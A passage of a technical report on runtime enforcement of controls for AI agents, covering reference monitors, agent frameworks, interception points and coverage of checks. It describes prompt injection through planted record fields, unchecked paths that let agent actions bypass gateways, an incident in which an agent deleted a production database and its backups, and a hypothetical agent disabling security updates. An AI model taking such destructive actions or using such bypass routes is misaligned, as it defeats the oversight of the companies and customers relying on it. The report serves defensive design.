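# Runtime enforcement of controls for autonomous AI agents across platforms

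## What it means to enforce a rule while an agent is running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out, and the model uses the results to choose the next action. A model without tools can only list steps for someone else to take. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a system as its hands. An agent queries databases, edits files and sends emails itself, usually without a person reviewing each step.

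Runtime enforcement means deciding whether to allow each action an agent attempts before it takes effect, with the power to stop it. Operating systems have done this for file access for half a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Enforcement is harder with agents because the requests come from a model whose behaviour nobody can verify in advance, and the work often runs through systems that belong to several companies.

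For example, a company might have a renewals assistant, an agent that prepares contract renewals. When an account manager asks it to start one customer's renewal, the assistant reads the customer's record in a sales database and analyses it with code in a cloud sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach. It then asks a mailing agent at a second company to email the customer. The first company has a rule that confidential customer data must not leave the company. The assistant has permission for each step, so any breach would come from the combination of steps.

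### The agent loop

The assistant works in a loop, and the chances to stop an action differ from step to step.

1. The host, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles the input: the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever earlier steps returned. The host can leave things out here. If the model runs on another company's servers, this is the last chance to keep data from reaching them.
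2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments. Nothing outside has changed yet. A well-trained model may decline a bad request at this point, which helps but guarantees nothing.
3. The tool call reaches the host. It is still only text, and software can inspect it. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for this kind of control, describes an action by its tool, operation, parameters, the identities behind it, the session so far and the time.
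4. The host carries out the call with real credentials. The moment just before this is the one that matters most for runtime enforcement. Once the request has left the host, only the receiving system can refuse it, for instance when the database rejects a query from an account without the right permission.
5. The result comes back to the host, which adds it to the next input, and the loop starts again.

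Whether a check at step 5 comes too late depends on the action. Errico separates an action's output, which returns to the agent, from its effect, which is the change in an outside system. When the assistant reads a customer record, the host can still withhold the record or remove fields from it before the model receives them. When the assistant sends an email, the output is only a receipt, and checking it can't stop the email. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between agents and their tools, covers both directions. Calls go through interception, rate limits and approval, and responses are scanned for threats.

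The enforcement point is the place in the software that intercepts an agent's action and applies a decision about it. A policy engine is software that makes this decision by applying written rules to a structured description of the action. In Errico's scheme, the engine can allow or deny the action, modify it, defer it, or require a person's approval. Engineers can put the enforcement point in a gateway, the agent's own code, the operating system or a vendor's product. They can back it up by limiting which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach.

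### Platforms

A platform is a system under one operator's control in which agents run or act, with its own accounts, logs and points of control. The renewals assistant uses several. A model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, receives the input and returns the output. It can refuse to answer, but it can't control the sales database. A cloud runtime, such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, runs the agent or its sandbox and can cut off its network access. The sales database is a business application with its own users and permissions. An employee's laptop is also a platform, and an awkward one because an agent running there may be able to reach that person's files and logins.

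Agent frameworks are a borderline case. A framework such as LangChain supplies the code that turns model output into tool calls, but it is a library, so whoever runs the process controls it. That may be the company itself or a vendor that sells the finished agent.

Each operator sees a different part of the work. The database's log records a query from a valid account but nothing about the email that follows. The second company receives a request to send some text, with no indication of where the text came from. The host is in the best position because the calls and results pass through it, but it can't see what happens after the hand-over to the second company.

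### Policy, monitoring, enforcement, repair

People say they have "a control" when they have any one of four quite different things.

A rule in the company handbook that confidential customer data must not leave the company is a written policy. The same rule in the assistant's standing instructions is also a written policy, because the model can fail to follow it. Before software can enforce the rule, somebody has to define its terms more precisely. They have to decide whether data leaves the company when the host sends the customer's record to an outside model provider, which may happen on every turn of the loop. They also have to decide which fields are confidential, because the email has to contain something from the record, if only a name and a renewal date.

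Monitoring records what happened and raises an alert. Errico criticizes the usual log-analysis tools for recording an "API call" when an agent emails customer data to an outside address just after reading the database. Better logs could capture what the agent did, but the alert would still come after the action, and Errico says agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute.

Unlike monitoring, enforcement holds an action until a decision arrives. If the check breaks or times out, the system must either block the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Microsoft's gateway specification requires every component to deny on error. Saltzer and Schroeder made the case for denying by default in 1975, arguing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block legitimate work,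 which users notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Repair, such as revoking a credential, restoring a database or telephoning the customer, happens after the action. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that reliable detection could sometimes replace prevention. If an army learns that the enemy has its tactical plan, it can draw up another. The owner of a leaked password can likewise change it, but a leaked customer record can't be replaced this way, so enforcing the renewals rule means stopping the email before it is sent. A company can have excellent logs and a well-rehearsed incident plan and still have no enforcement. An auditor can check by asking to see an action that the system refused.

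### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the requirements a check of this kind must meet before anyone should rely on it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel was concerned about a malicious user who already had a legitimate account. An agent under an attacker's influence is in much the same position, because it is already inside the system and has valid credentials.

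Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object (a file, say) and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

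- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs is exempt, Anderson adds, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Commercial systems of the time failed all three, and Anderson described one that ran on a machine called the HIS 635. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the reference monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000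 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

An agent can easily be built with the same faults. If the host checks every tool call but code in the sandbox can open network connections on its own, that code can bypass the check. If the agent can edit the file that holds its rules, the check is not tamper-proof. If the check consists of asking a language model whether an action looks safe, it fails the third requirement, because nobody can test a model completely. Errico similarly argues that the model cannot serve as a security boundary, because the same input can produce different outputs and the reasoning in between cannot be verified. A model can still be useful as a filter, but it cannot give the assurance Anderson wanted.

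Saltzer and Schroeder call the first requirement complete mediation, and they extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since permissions change. Guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand includes a hypothetical example of this fault. A support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on cached approvals. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can then reach account functions that should require a fresh check for each request.

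### Permitted actions that do harm

A reference monitor can work flawlessly and still allow a harmful action, because it only checks actions against a list of permissions. Keeping that list short limits the damage an error or attack can do. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The renewals assistant needs to read one customer's record at a time, but it does not need to export the customer table.

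Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It works because data and instructions reach the model in the same stream of text. The agencies mention phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the renewals case, an attacker could plant text in the notes field of the customer record if outsiders can write to that field through a web form. The account manager might never see the planted text, and the resulting tool call would carry the assistant's ordinary credentials.

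The confused deputy is the older problem of a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from his time at Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system checked the request and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there.

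Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, which they could do only if they had the right to write to that file.

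The renewals assistant could make the same mistake. If its service account can read every customer's records but the account manager is allowed to see only a few, the manager can use the assistant to read the rest. Complete mediation won't prevent this unless the check also accounts for whose request the assistant is carrying out.

### MCP and agent-to-agent protocols

Two common protocols determine much of what an enforcement point can inspect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how agents connect to outside tools and data. Its main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to a release post by its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads are a loose measure of use. In the design set out in *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host application creates a separate client for each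 server, and each server offers some tools or data. The full conversation stays with the host, which is also responsible for security policy and user consent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) assigns that job to the host but cannot make the host do it. The previous version of its *Specification* (2025) states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) similarly states that safe defaults depend on careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. The July 2026 version of MCP makes it easier to check which tool is being called, because requests over HTTP now carry the tool's name in a header and a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message. The arguments remain in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can decide whether the assistant may use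 the email tool but cannot tell who the recipient is. According to SiliconANGLE's report on an analysis by the network company Akamai, the new version also leaves developers and platform operators with security decisions that the protocol used to enforce.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent pass work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent verify its counterpart's identity. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to cooperate without access to each other's internals. That makes commercial sense, but the renewals rule becomes hard to enforce because the assistant's host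 can inspect the message it hands over, but not what the second company's agent then does with it, even if that agent's card has a valid signature.

Anderson noticed the same weakness in the networks of 1972. Computers accepted each other's messages on what he called the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, and a malicious user in control of one node might compromise the whole network. He offered no solution and recommended more research.

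Saltzer and Schroeder called rules that follow information after its release "putting strings on information". Their example is a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Systems that could do this were rare and incomplete in 1975. One of them, ADEPT, marked every output file with the highest classification among the data that went into it. The renewals rule needs a similar security label on the customer record, one that stays with every copy. The company's own software can carry the label from the database into the sandbox and on to the draft email. At the second company, the label has an effect only if that company's software reads it and acts on it.

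## Why runtime control is the hardest part of a security framework to deliver

A security framework is a published set of risks and controls that an organisation can work through and an auditor can check. The main ones for AI agents come from national cyber agencies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and OWASP, an open-source community known for its lists of software risks. All of them include some control over what an agent does while it runs, but they give much less detail on how to build it.

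### What the frameworks ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it issued with its five partner agencies in May 2026, sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from agents that hold more access than their job needs, or whose credentials someone can steal.
- Design and configuration risks include unvetted third-party components and permissions that software checks only once, at start-up.
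- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools, which let one failure spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component caused an action.

The agencies recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. They want agents to stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations, and designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They don't specify what information the decision point should have about the agent's earlier steps, or how it should handle a request that another company's system will carry out. They acknowledge gaps in the available tools and call the relevant standards immature.

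OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications includes "agent goal hijack", "memory and context poisoning" and "insecure inter-agent communication", according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The remedies are general, such as input validation, least privilege and human oversight.

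OWASP has since moved closer to implementation. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had taken over a donated standard for runtime enforcement. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines the hooks that an agent platform should expose, which are points in its code where outside software can intervene, and how rules can act through them. The same rule should then work on several agent frameworks, provided the companies behind those platforms add the hooks.

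NIST has two relevant projects, but neither has yet produced guidance that an engineer could build from. One is developing overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for one type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* includes plans for one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) In early December 2026, the project had an annotated outline for predictive AI but no draft of either agent overlay.

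The other project, run by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), covers identity and permissions. It began in February with a concept paper made up largely of questions. In October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it may do should be kept separate from what it decides to try. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as taking comments, with a draft project description to come.

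| Framework | What it asks for at runtime | How far it explains how |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | A policy decision for each request; a stop when in doubt; human approval for high-impact actions | Lists practices, with no design for the decision point |
| OWASP's agentic list, as summarised by TechRepublic | Least agency, least privilege, input validation, human oversight | Names kinds of measure |
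| Agent Control Standard, OWASP GenAI Security Project | Rules that act through hooks in the agent platform | Defines the hooks; platforms have to add them |
| Agent identity project, NCCoE | Minimal, revocable access for each agent; predictable access decisions | Principles so far; practice guide planned |
| Control overlays, NIST | Controls from SP 800-53 for single and multiple agents | No agent draft by early December 2026 |

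David Soto, head of security at the vendor Trellix, described the US government's efforts as "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. That seems fair for NIST's documents on agents, partly because drafting is slow and partly because the runtime control they have to describe is difficult.

### Five properties of agent actions

Errico attributes the difficulty to five properties of agent actions: irreversibility, speed, harm by combination, untrusted orchestration and excess privilege.

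Software can filter a model's text before anyone reads it, but a tool call may change a database or move money at once. IT Brew reports that in May an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A confirmation step would have given someone a chance to stop the deletion, and the company could have restored the data from backups that the agent's credentials couldn't reach.

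The confirmation step is hard to apply widely because agents make tool calls faster than anyone can carefully review them. Software therefore has to decide almost all of them, using criteria that someone has written beforehand. Security staff at Amazon's cloud business AWS and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, propose measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) points out that the unit is minutes while agents act in milliseconds.

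The renewals assistant is an example of harm by combination, because it has permission for each step but the steps together cause harm. Untrusted orchestration means that prompt injection may have influenced the model and the code that plan the steps, so an enforcement point can't rely on the agent's stated reason for an action.

The last property, excess privilege, violates the least-privilege principle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

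Each of these properties is familiar on its own. Trading software also acts faster than people can follow, and its mistakes are hard to undo, but people wrote and tested its rules before it ran. Agents are unusual in that one property tends to make the remedy for another impractical. Irreversible actions need a human check, but agents act too fast for people to check most calls. Software could decide instead, but judging a combination of steps requires information about the agent's goal, and the agent's own account of that goal is unreliable. Excess privilege is the exception because an organisation can fix it before the agent starts, with access management it already has, although Errico is right that an over-powerful account makes every other failure worse.

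### What access control leaves out

Access control determines whether a given credential may call a given resource. For an agent, the right decision often depends on what it has already read. If the renewals assistant asks the mailing agent to send a holiday greeting before it has opened any records, the request is harmless. After it has opened records, a request from the same account to the same address could contain the customer's confidential terms. An access list that contains only accounts and resources can't distinguish the two requests.

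Errico finds this fault in most existing tools. API gateways check identity and limit call rates but cannot judge whether a call makes sense given what the agent has accessed. Firewalls protect the edge of a network, but the agent works inside it.

Policy engines can take more into account if somebody supplies the information. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends two common ones, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, for denying tool calls by default, which it describes as the most important design pattern for agent security. Microsoft says such engines are mature but have no model of the agent loop. They don't determine when to ask for a decision, what information to collect first, or how to make the host enforce the answer. Microsoft is promoting its own specification and so has an interest in pointing out this gap, but its description is accurate as far as it goes and compatible with the AWS and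 SANS advice. A company that installs a policy engine still has to build the part that records what the assistant has read and supplies that information to the engine.

Even with that information, the right decision may be unclear. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper behind NIST's identity project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. A user might have access to each source and still not be entitled to the combination. The researchers also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Conventional software performs a fairly stable set of actions, which an administrator can turn into permissions. An agent may take different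 actions each time to reach the same result, so permissions tight enough to prevent excess privilege also block legitimate work.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

No monitor can enforce some rules, however well it is built. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps one at a time, and halts the program if the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

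At step *i*, the monitor must decide whether to halt the program based only on the first *i* steps. If those steps look bad but some continuation would make the whole run acceptable, halting might stop a run that would have been fine, while waiting might allow the damage to happen. Only safety properties avoid this problem, because the monitor can detect from the steps so far that the rule is about to be permanently broken.

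One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a certain file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "has not read", moves to "has read" when the program opens the file, and then blocks every message. A monitor can therefore stop harm by combination if it observes both steps and records the first. The same two states would prevent the renewals assistant from sending anything once it had opened a customer record.

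They would also block the renewal email. The company wants a narrower rule that only forbids the email from revealing anything in the confidential fields. Checking that rule exactly requires comparing this run with another in which those fields held different values, to see whether the email changed, but a monitor observes only one run. Schneider's result therefore excludes exact enforcement of rules about information flow, and engineers have to use a stricter substitute that also blocks some harmless emails. A monitor also can't guarantee that the customer eventually receives the notice, because halting a program can't make it do anything.

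Rules about intent are also hard to enforce because intent doesn't appear among the steps of a run. An account manager doing their job and one stealing a customer list can produce runs with the same request, query and email, so a monitor has to treat the two alike. It can still compare an action with things it can observe, above all the user's request. Errico proposes this approach and calls it intent alignment. For example, deleting database records looks dangerous, but it is reasonable if the user asked the agent to clean up their test data.

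Checking that an agent's actions match the user's request works when the request is honest. In a hypothetical case from the agencies, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent, which has write access to the whole file system, installs the patch and deletes the logs. A check against the request would allow the deletion because the user asked for it. A check on who was asking would block it because the insider was not in the group with administrator rights.

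In its concept paper, NIST asks how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but the agent's statement would come from the same model that an attacker may have influenced. NIST describes a more promising idea in an August 2026 post, which the Japanese technology site @IT covers in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. A person approves a "flight plan" in advance, and the system stops the agent if it leaves the plan. In Schneider's terms, this replaces a rule about intent with a safety property. The plan may be wrong or too loose, but software can at least detect when the agent departs from it.

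Schneider's monitor can only halt a program, while engines of the kind Errico describes can also modify an action or hold it for review. But these engines can still act only on the steps they observe, so even a rule as simple as "no sending after reading" can fail when some steps happen at a second company.

### How ready organisations are

The many available figures on readiness are hard to use. Help Net Security reports that McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, puts AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%. According to IT Brew, 65% of enterprises surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported at least one agent-related incident that caused harm such as data exposure or disruption.

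Neither figure measures how many organisations can block an agent's action or stop a running agent. "Governance" might mean a committee and a written policy. An incident might happen at a company with good enforcement on most of its agents and none on the one that failed. The figures make it plausible that adoption has grown faster than control, but they don't support a claim such as "one company in ten can stop its agents".

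Even monitoring, which is easier than enforcement, takes time to set up. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on the highest-risk agents before tuning any detection rules, because tools that model human users misread agents' behavior. Help Net Security notes that these agents are running during that period with untuned rules.

### Whether "hardest" is the right word

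Making models resist prompt injection is probably a harder scientific problem than anything above. Nobody can guarantee it, and a company that buys its model from a provider has little influence over it. But the frameworks don't require the company to solve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models and works for the security vendor Exabeam, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around it. Runtime control therefore has to catch whatever the model lets through.

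Finding all the agents in use is a stronger candidate for the hardest part, because a company can't check the actions of an agent it doesn't know about. The agencies recommend keeping a registry, comparing it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Keeping a registry is harder when agents run on laptops. According to @IT, NIST warns that an agent running under an employee's own account can act as that employee and is difficult to track centrally. IBM, which sells security products, found in 2025 that organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Those organisations may also have been careless in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference. For a company with no inventory, finding agents is the first obstacle and may well be the largest. But even a partial inventory is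 useful and the company can improve it over months, whereas an enforcement point has to decide on each action while that action waits.

Accountability is difficult for some of the same reasons. In the agencies' example, several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent or design choice was responsible. But investigators work afterwards, so they can ask the second company for its records, interview the account manager and change their minds. The renewals assistant's host can do none of this in the moment before the email goes out.

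So it is defensible to call runtime control the hardest part for an organisation to deliver, if the claim is about rules that depend on context. Some runtime control is easy. Errico puts actions such as deleting a production database in a "forbidden" class that software can block without knowing anything about the session. A company can set up such rules quickly wherever it controls the call.

The agencies would also resist the idea that agents need a new discipline, because they regard AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". They want organisations to secure them within existing frameworks, using proven methods such as identity management, layered defences and incident response. Much of the AWS and SANS advice fits that view, including limiting each database query to what the user may see, before any data reaches the model, and keeping backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach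 them. It also advises against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. If outsiders can write to the notes field, the renewals assistant has all three. Splitting it into separate agents would remove much of the need for a clever check on the email.

These methods deal well with excess privilege and reduce the damage from irreversible actions. They help less with combinations of permitted steps, and the agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The renewals assistant handles confidential customer data, so a company that followed this advice would not yet deploy it.

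## Choosing where to intercept an agent's actions

A company that deploys the renewals assistant despite that advice has to decide where to put its enforcement points. Errico describes four places: a gateway on the tool protocol, code inside the agent framework, the operating system kernel, and hooks that a vendor supplies in its own product. He treats a fifth place, the resource that receives the call, as a fallback for vendors that offer no hooks. The resource deserves more attention because it is sometimes the only place the company controls.

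### Five places for a check

A gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tools. The agent connects to it as if it were the tool server, and the gateway forwards the calls it permits. It can read an MCP call's tool name, arguments and result, so it can check who will receive an email and what the email contains. It can't read the user's original request or the model's reasoning unless the host passes them along. A gateway is easy to install because only the tool's address changes in the agent's configuration, but anyone who can change the address back can remove the check, unless the network blocks other routes. Shell commands, local files and direct database connections all bypass a gateway. *Mandato* (2026), a design for an MCP gateway, prevents agents from connecting directly to the tool servers by having those servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity.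 That works if the company runs the tool servers or can persuade whoever does to add this restriction.

Code inside the agent framework can run a check just before each tool function. This check has access to the most information, including the user's request, the whole conversation and the agent's memory. Developers have to build it in and maintain it as the framework changes, and they can remove it. A bug or malicious code in the same process can skip the check by calling a tool function directly. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a framework that sends local and MCP tools through one permission check, which can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. The check applies fixed safety rules first. If the agent is in read-only mode, it then denies any tool not marked as read-only. Next, it applies restrictions for the current run, the company's rules and the presets for the agent's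 current mode, in that order. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead unless the tool's own settings require confirmation. A tool with careless settings can therefore run without anyone having permitted it, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying by default.

Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that inspect these requests and can refuse them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built a policy engine this way. One of their example rules requires the agent to test its code before committing it to the project. If the agent runs a script that contains a commit command, a check on tool calls detects only the script, while a kernel check catches the commit. But the kernel has no record of the user's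 request or of which tool call a file operation belongs to, and it can't read encrypted traffic. Only someone with administrator rights on the machine can remove the check, so the agent must not have those rights.

A kernel check alone can judge some combinations of actions, although Errico says it can't. ActPlane labels files and processes, so it can enforce a rule that data from a certain file must not reach the network. It doesn't inspect file contents, though, so it couldn't tell a renewal date from the customer's confidential terms. Zheng and colleagues also analysed 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects. About 45% concerned operations a kernel can check, 38% required reading file contents, and the rest were about reasoning or style. The share a kernel can check would probably be lower for an office agent, whose rules are mostly about what a message contains.

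ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% for agent workloads and by up to 8.4% for compiling an operating system kernel. Errico rates the effort of installing a kernel check as "none", which seems optimistic. In *guardscope*, a study measuring which actions various controls check, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) could load ActPlane on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

Vendor hooks are for agents that run as a vendor's finished product, where the customer controls neither the code, the machine nor the network. The vendor's software sends each proposed action to the customer's policy service and waits for an answer. OWASP's Agent Control Standard is an attempt to standardize these hooks. Errico insists that no tool call may take effect before the answer arrives, because otherwise the hook only monitors the agent. The vendor decides how much of the conversation to send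 and can change or remove the hook. The customer also has to trust that every action passes through it.

Finally, the resource itself can refuse a call. The sales database can limit each query to the customers that the account manager may see. Every route to the live data ends at the database, so sandbox code that connects directly goes through the same check as an MCP call. But the database can't take the later email into account, and it can't protect copies that have already left it, such as an exported file or text in the model's input.

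| Place | What it can inspect | What it can't inspect | Who can switch it off | Cost of installing | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments, results | Model's reasoning; user's request, unless the host sends it | Whoever controls the agent's configuration or the network | Low: a change of address, plus network rules | Shell commands, local files, direct connections |
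| Agent framework | Request, conversation, memory, arguments | What a tool does once it has started | Developers; other code in the same process | Medium: integration and upkeep | Tool functions without the check; programs that tools start |
| Kernel | File, process and network operations | User's request, tool identity, encrypted content | Administrator of the machine | Depends on the kernel version; needs administrator rights | Operations without a hook; anything on other machines |
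| Vendor hook | Whatever the vendor sends | Everything else in the product | Vendor | Low if the hook exists; otherwise impossible | Any action for which the vendor does not call the hook |
| Receiving resource | Account, query, data requested | Purpose, earlier and later steps | Owner of the resource | Separate accounts and detailed permissions | Copies held elsewhere; resources of other companies |

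### AARM's decisions and records

Wherever the check sits, yes and no are not enough. Errico requires five possible decisions:

- Allow: the action goes ahead unchanged.
- Deny: the action has no effect, and the system records the reason.
- Modify: the action goes ahead with different arguments. The renewal email might go out without the customer's discount.
- Step up: the action waits for stronger authorisation, meaning a person's approval. The account manager might have to confirm an email to a new address.
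- Defer: the action waits because the engine lacks the information to decide. The host may not yet have reported how sensitive the customer's record is.

Errico requires the engine to defer an action if a rule refers to information missing from the session, if two rules of equal priority conflict, or if a confidence score, where the system has one, falls below a set threshold. Actions that depend on the deferred one must also wait, while others should continue. If nobody resolves the deferral in time, the action is denied by default. The system must cap the number of waiting actions so that an agent can't pile them up indefinitely.

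Some interception points can't carry out all five decisions. ActPlane can block an operation, kill the process or notify the agent, but only a gateway or the framework can remove a discount from an email. The specification is also inconsistent about whether controls may fail open. Its core requirements prohibit any mode in which actions bypass the policy check, but its description of framework code lets the operator choose to fail open. A buyer should therefore ask explicitly for fail-closed behaviour.

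Each decision has to produce a receipt, a signed record of the action, the session's context, the identities behind it, the decision, the rule that led to it and the outcome. An auditor can verify the signature offline and detect any later change. Errico also recommends that each entry in the session's history contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The assistant's receipts would contain the text of its emails, so the company has to protect the receipts as carefully as the customer records. An action that bypasses the enforcement point leaves no receipt, so a set of valid receipts isn't evidence that the system checked every action.

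The software company Vanta contributed Errico's specification to the CSAI Foundation, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), and Errico still leads its development. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), the short version that the Alliance publishes, requires a vendor that claims conformance to run its system in production and submit evidence to the working group. Requirements for coordination among several agents are planned for version 2, so the current conformance test provides only weak evidence of what happens after the hand-over to the second company.

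### What 95% coverage means over ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of passing an enforcement point. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About 40% of runs would contain at least one unchecked action. For every action to be checked in 99% of runs, each step would need about a 99.9% chance of being checked.

Missed checks are probably not independent. With the same 95% average, 95% of runs would be fully checked if all the misses fell in the same 5% of runs, but only 50% would be if each miss fell in a different run. In practice, coverage depends mostly on the path an action takes. In a given configuration, a database query is always checked if it goes through the gateway and never checked if sandbox code connects to the database directly. An attacker who discovers the direct connection will steer the agent towards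 it, so average coverage in ordinary work is a poor guide to coverage during an attack.

Even counting the paths is difficult. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws the developer's earlier claim that Anima OS, an operating system for agents, checks all 123 paths by which an agent could reach the system. It reports that a rebuilt test found 59 paths, with checks on 43 of them (73%). That percentage should not be used in the formula above, because an agent might use the unchecked paths constantly or never.

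### Finding the unchecked paths

Toyoda and colleagues provide a good starting list of 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. By their analysis, a basic gateway checks one of them unconditionally, a check in the framework covers five, and a kernel check could cover 13. Five paths escape every place except the kernel:

- file or network operations that a tool's code performs directly;
- traffic through a helper program on the same machine;
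- jobs handed to a scheduler;
- processes that keep running after the tool call has returned;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the host.

The researchers also replayed 15 fixed actions against real controls while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A framework check and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but eight other actions, such as file writes and network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it had no hooks for them. The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage figures rest on analysis. An action counted as checked if it reached an enforcement point, whether or not the decision there was correct.

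To make such a list for the renewals assistant, the company should start from what could happen to the customer's data and work back through every route the software allows. The official tools are only some of those routes. Suppose the company has installed one gateway, for MCP calls over HTTP:

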